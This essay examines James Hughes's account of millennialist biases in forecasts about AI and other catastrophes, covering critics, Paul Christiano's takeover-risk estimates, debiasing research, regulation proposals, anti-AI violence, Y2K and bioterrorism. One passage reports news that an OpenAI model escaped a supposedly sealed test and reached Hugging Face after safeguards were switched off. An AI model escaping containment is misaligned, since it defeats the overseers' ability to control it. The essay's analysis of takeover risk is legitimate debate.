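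Kelly objected more directly in 2026, in a conversation that Nils Gilman describes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. Kelly finds it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everyone, with nothing in between. He expects gradual, uneven improvement that also creates new problems. Gilman, a historian, compares the AI industry with the political movements that the philosopher Eric Voegelin accused of trying to bring about the final judgement of history by human effort. He thinks the heads of AI companies see their missions in messianic terms. Gilman also calls Kelly an "unapologetic techno-determinist", so Kelly shares at least one of the attitudes that Hughes criticises.

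Kelly's other argument is that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before lift-off. This is correct, because a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about a thousandfold in any 15-year period. One therefore cannot date the Singularity from the curve alone. The objection is weaker against Vinge, because a machine that could improve itself might change the rate of growth.

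Philip Ball wrote *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September, saying that AI developers believed their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%. Ball accepts that both men were sincere, but complains that no one asked how Hubinger reached that figure. He thinks such claims distract from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, and may even advertise AI by making it sound powerful.

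Ball's best point resembles Hughes's complaint about treating technology as independent of people. News reports said an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" when it escaped a supposedly sealed test and reached the data platform Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that OpenAI had switched off the normal safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Calling the model rogue hides the company's responsibility. The danger may still be real, since careless companies may also build dangerous machines.

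Other critics go further and treat religious language as a reason for disbelief. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Sam Kahn (2026) concluded that Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 was a religious vision and not an economic forecast. It can be both, and people can check in 2036 whether Musk was right. An essay for the Social Science Research Council cites a list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world. The list is a good reason to distrust prophets in general, but it is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction.

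### The Singularitarian reply

Singularitarians answer that their forecast differs from the Rapture. They argue that human engineers, not God, would cause the Singularity, and that the case for it rests on measurable trends. They also say the outcome is uncertain because it depends on what people do.

The first difference is real, and the second is real wherever a forecaster presents evidence that others can check. The third fits Coxon well, since he resigned in the hope of changing the outcome, but it fits poorly with Kurzweil's unstoppable trends. It is also unfair to religion. Cannon, who applies Hughes's four biases to his own Mormon tradition, argues that prophecies of disaster can be warnings meant to encourage people to prevent it.

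If false warnings of catastrophe sound religious only modestly more often than true ones, sounding religious should only modestly lower our confidence in a warning. In an example with invented figures, 90% of false warnings sound religious. If 90% of true warnings do too, because any real threat to humanity involves ruin and urgent appeals, the resemblance is not evidence either way. If only 60% of true warnings do, someone who had given a warning a 10% chance of being true should lower that to about 7% after noticing that it sounds religious.

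A forecaster's psychology matters more when other people cannot check the reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala found that dates for human-level AI rested almost entirely on expert judgement, and that the experts had received hardly any feedback to learn from. Hubinger's 10% seems to be a similar judgement, and Hughes's biases could plausibly have influenced it alongside the evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* makes this argument about the philosopher Toby Ord, suggesting that implicit religious narratives led him to overstate the danger from AI in his estimates of existential risk. To establish that, one would still need to show where Ord's reasoning goes wrong.

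Hughes treats the Singularity's resemblance to religion, like his four biases, as a reason for self-examination, not as a test of whether a forecast is true. He notes that most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison, though Kurzweil jokingly posed as a street prophet with a sign announcing that the Singularity is near. The futurist John Smart welcomes it, likening his "Global Brain" of connected people and machines to the union with God foreseen by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In the abstract of *Millennial Tendencies*, Hughes hopes to "tap millennialism's energy without being led astray by it".

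### Hughes and Sennesh on TESCREAL

Hughes later defended futurists against critics he thought had gone too far. Émile Torres, who had argued against Pinker that fear of catastrophe can motivate people, coined the acronym TESCREAL with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* explains that Torres and Gebru use it for a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley.

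In a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected that the TESCREAL label encourages a conspiracy theory about technology elites. They shared some of the criticisms of the philosophies it groups together, but argued that each has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. Hughes had some evidence for this in the case of transhumanism, since left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one in his surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007. He and Sennesh criticized the acronym again in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*.

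The movements do overlap. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and is a leading longtermist. Critics can notice such connections without believing in a conspiracy, but they go wrong when they hold everyone in the group responsible for what one member thinks. Hughes risks a similar mistake in his chapter when he describes "most Singularitarians" as fatalistic, because he documents that fatalism mainly in Kurzweil.

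## Hughes's remedies and how they have fared

Hughes writes that "few will be immune" to millennialist biases when thinking about the end of the world, so his advice is about how to live with them. At the end of his chapter, he recommends that people question their own reactions, take politics seriously, regulate whole fields of technology instead of singling out people or firms, and use the energy of millennialism to prevent disasters.

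### Questioning one's own forecast

Hughes calls the first remedy "historically informed cognitive therapy". He says people who study catastrophic risks should check whether they are ignoring counterfactuals or other analyses that would undermine their first reaction. He does not write out questions for this check, but they might look like this.

| Bias | Question for the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Apocalyptic pessimism | Which step of my argument would a well-informed optimist reject? |
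| Utopian optimism | What am I assuming will turn up in time? |
| Fatalist passivity | How would my estimate change if governments or companies acted differently? |
| Messianism | Am I giving one group a special role, and does it really have one? |

A warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano is a good test. Christiano helped invent a way to train AI models on human feedback, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

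Christiano shows little sign of fatalism. He gives different figures for different policies and hopes governments will slow development. He also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take 6 to 12 months (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The question about pessimism is more productive. A 50% risk over three years equals a steady risk of about 21% a year, which is consistent with "significantly more" than 10% next year at full speed. Christiano also sees about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow. If only a superintelligence could take over, a risk above 10% implies that a takeover would follow in more than 30% of the cases where one is built. An optimist could dispute either estimate. Christiano supports the 1 in 3 estimate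 by citing hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. The 30% estimate depends on whether people could control a superintelligence, and he gives no current method better than even odds of working.

Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves work out how to keep a superintelligence under control, but he hardly counts on it. He also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. The large role this gives the two companies seems to fairly reflect who builds the leading models, though a board member of one of them has reason to ask himself the question.

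The coming year will not settle whether 10% is right, because someone who put the risk at 1% would also expect to survive.

His audience could use the questions too. Wells's subtitle attributes to Christiano the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". But in the passage Wells quotes, Christiano called an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%.

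### Does knowing about a bias reduce it?

Readers of Hughes's list of biases will probably recognise their opponents in it first, since psychologists have found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross surveyed students and airport travellers, who rated themselves less biased than their classmates, their fellow travellers or the average American. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read how that bias might have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate. Intelligence doesn't seem to help. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that the blind spot was, if anything, slightly larger in people with higher cognitive ability.

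Specific instructions reduce bias better than general ones. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty research for and against it. Asking the students to be fair and unbiased had little effect. Asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite made them more even-handed. Hughes's advice to look for counterfactuals is closer to the second instruction.

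Training can also help. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a video and a computer game that taught people about several common biases. The game, which included practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% at both points. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tried such training on 290 graduate students, who solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* without knowing it was a test. Students trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their initial hypothesis.

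The evidence closest to Hughes's subject comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years. But those forecasters answered questions that events soon settled, and someone estimating the risk of extinction gets no such feedback. Hughes also did not test whether his own four categories improve anyone's judgement.

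### Politics and the companies

Hughes wants anyone who worries about the future of humanity to ask how political engagement and state policy could change it. He thinks people who dismiss politics as slow and uncertain are more willing to accept authoritarian leaders, or violence, to get quick results.

By late 2026 few people could accuse the AI-risk movement of neglecting the state. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency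 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

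Hughes's worry about messianism applies to these proposals because they leave a few companies to decide when the technology is safe. One company acting alone may also achieve very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI's plan for a joint limit addresses that problem in principle, but it relies on agreement among competitors with strong commercial reasons to continue. A government could enforce a limit on all of them.

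Governments are slower, however. Britain cannot conclude its compact before 2027, but Christiano sees meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. Anyone who accepts his timetable has a reason other than bias to doubt that diplomacy will come soon enough. That is a reason for companies to show restraint in the meantime, and Christiano wants both governments and companies to act. The compact is still only a proposal and the lawsuit is a few weeks old, so neither is evidence that politics reduces the risk.

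### Dividing the world into friends and enemies

Hughes also explains how beliefs about the end of the world can lead to violence. Millennialists tend to divide people into those who share their view of history and those who do not. If they believe humanity's future is at stake, they see their opponents as a danger to everyone and almost any means of stopping them as justified. They see people who preach a mistaken version of the faith as even more dangerous, because such people can mislead the righteous from within.

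His examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Another is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed 3 people and injured 23 in a long bombing campaign against people he associated with modern technology. Hughes predicted similar violence whenever millenarians assign particular scientists, politicians, firms or agencies a special role in their account of the end times.

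In 2012 Hughes pointed to new cases in which anarchist groups inspired by Kaczynski had claimed responsibility for shooting a nuclear-engineering executive in Italy and for attempted bombings of nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland. He was also puzzled that so few people who feared murderous machines had done anything more drastic than donate a little money to research. He suggested this was because they had rarely grown up with guns and seldom lived near one another. The rarity of drastic action is a problem for his theory, which makes violence seem a more natural response than it has proved to be.

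His remedy is to regulate entire fields and to remember that any scientist, firm or agency can do both good and harm. Biologists set a precedent, described in the blog essay *On AI Doom*, when they suspended some research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the moratorium with agreed containment measures in 1975. The rules applied to kinds of experiment, so nobody had to decide which biologists were good or bad.

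In April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), the authorities allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail that set a gate on fire, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. No one was hurt. Federal prosecutors allege that he carried a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" and advocated killing others. Prosecutors also say he had a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports.

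If the allegations are true, the case closely resembles what Hughes predicted, but it cannot confirm his theory. He gave no date or rate, so an attack on some technologist was likely to fit his prediction eventually. Psychosis may also have been the main cause, with AI only its subject. To test Hughes's explanation, researchers would have to compare people who see AI executives as enemies in a final struggle with people who fear AI just as much but do not see the executives that way. The campaign group PauseAI says the accused joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which both warn of grave dangers from AI, condemned the attack.

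Violent threats against AI companies were rising by July, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), but people can make such threats without fearing extinction. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found some of the most threatening language in disputes over new data centres, where activists often target local officials. Residents can be angry about a building next door without holding any theory of history. Combs (2026) cites experts in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* whose explanation is closer to Hughes's. They think that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

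If desperation is part of the cause, regulation might reduce violence by giving people another way to press their grievances. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes an analysis that makes this argument and calls the lack of accountability for AI "a counterterrorism variable". But field-wide rules need people to apply them, and the Soufan Center cites a warning by the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage that attackers may turn to unprotected local officials as executives improve their security.

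### The Year 2000 bug

Hughes's example of millennial energy used well is the response to the Year 2000 computer bug. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had stored years as two digits, so old software might mistake 2000 for 1900. Writers warned that power plants, air traffic control and sewers could all fail at midnight. Some Christians saw a sign of the End Times, and secular survivalists bought guns, generators and food. Meanwhile hundreds of thousands of engineers learned to read and repair decades-old code, and very little happened on 1 January 2000. *On AI Doom* gives an estimated cost of $300–600 billion for the work.

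Hughes reports that many analysts credit the Y2K repairs with preventing serious trouble. The economist John Quiggin was more sceptical in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), because countries that had spent far less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had little trouble.

Quiggin's comparison is good evidence of waste, but it doesn't show that the work was unnecessary. Software companies sold the same corrected products everywhere, so countries that started late benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Some also depended less on computers. Where organisations missed the bug, it could do harm. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, software miscalculated mothers' ages after the new year and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong screening results for Down's syndrome. The early repairs to critical systems were probably worth the money, but much of the later spending may not have been.

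It is harder to tell how much apocalyptic anxiety contributed. In Hughes's favor, the engineer Peter de Jager drew attention to the bug in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". But the people who stocked up on food did not repair the software, and companies had ordinary reasons to fix it, such as fear of lawsuits. The problem also had a known cause and a fixed date, and engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Few of the other dangers in Bostrom and Ćirković's book allow such a simple test.

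### Bioterrorism and pandemics

Hughes blames American spending on bioterrorism partly on apocalyptic fear. That spending began before the attacks of September 2001. Details of the Soviet weapons programme emerged in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration began large preparedness programmes. The journalist Laurie Garrett warned that the money would do more good in global public health.

In 2005, Kurzweil and Joy condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome as a recipe for a weapon. They called for international agreements to limit such publications and proposed a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Hughes notes that within a year, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against the 1918 strain.

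COVID-19 supported Garrett's view of the priorities. Whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory accident, it was not a terrorist attack, and it killed millions, compared with five deaths from the anthrax letters of 2001. Before the pandemic, according to *On AI Doom*, the United States had about 12 million N95 masks in stock against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. The managers of the national stockpile asked for $1 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines, and received $700 million. The essay is a personal blog post, but its account fits 2021 reporting by Chris Hamby and Sheryl Gay Stolberg of the *New York Times* that nearly half of the stockpile's budget had gone to one company's anthrax vaccines for most of the previous decade.

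One pandemic cannot show that the risk of bioterrorism was small, since an unlikely attack could still be worse than COVID-19. Preparations for bioterrorism and for natural pandemics also overlap. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded the biotechnology company Moderna up to $25 million to develop the mRNA technology that Moderna later used in its COVID-19 vaccine. Kurzweil and Joy's programme of defences against viruses would have helped whatever the source of the outbreak.

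Their call to restrict publication looks worse after COVID-19, because Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine within days of scientists releasing the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020. But that virus was already spreading, so its genome gave an attacker little they could not already get. The 1918 strain had disappeared, and publishing its genome made it easier for someone to bring it back.
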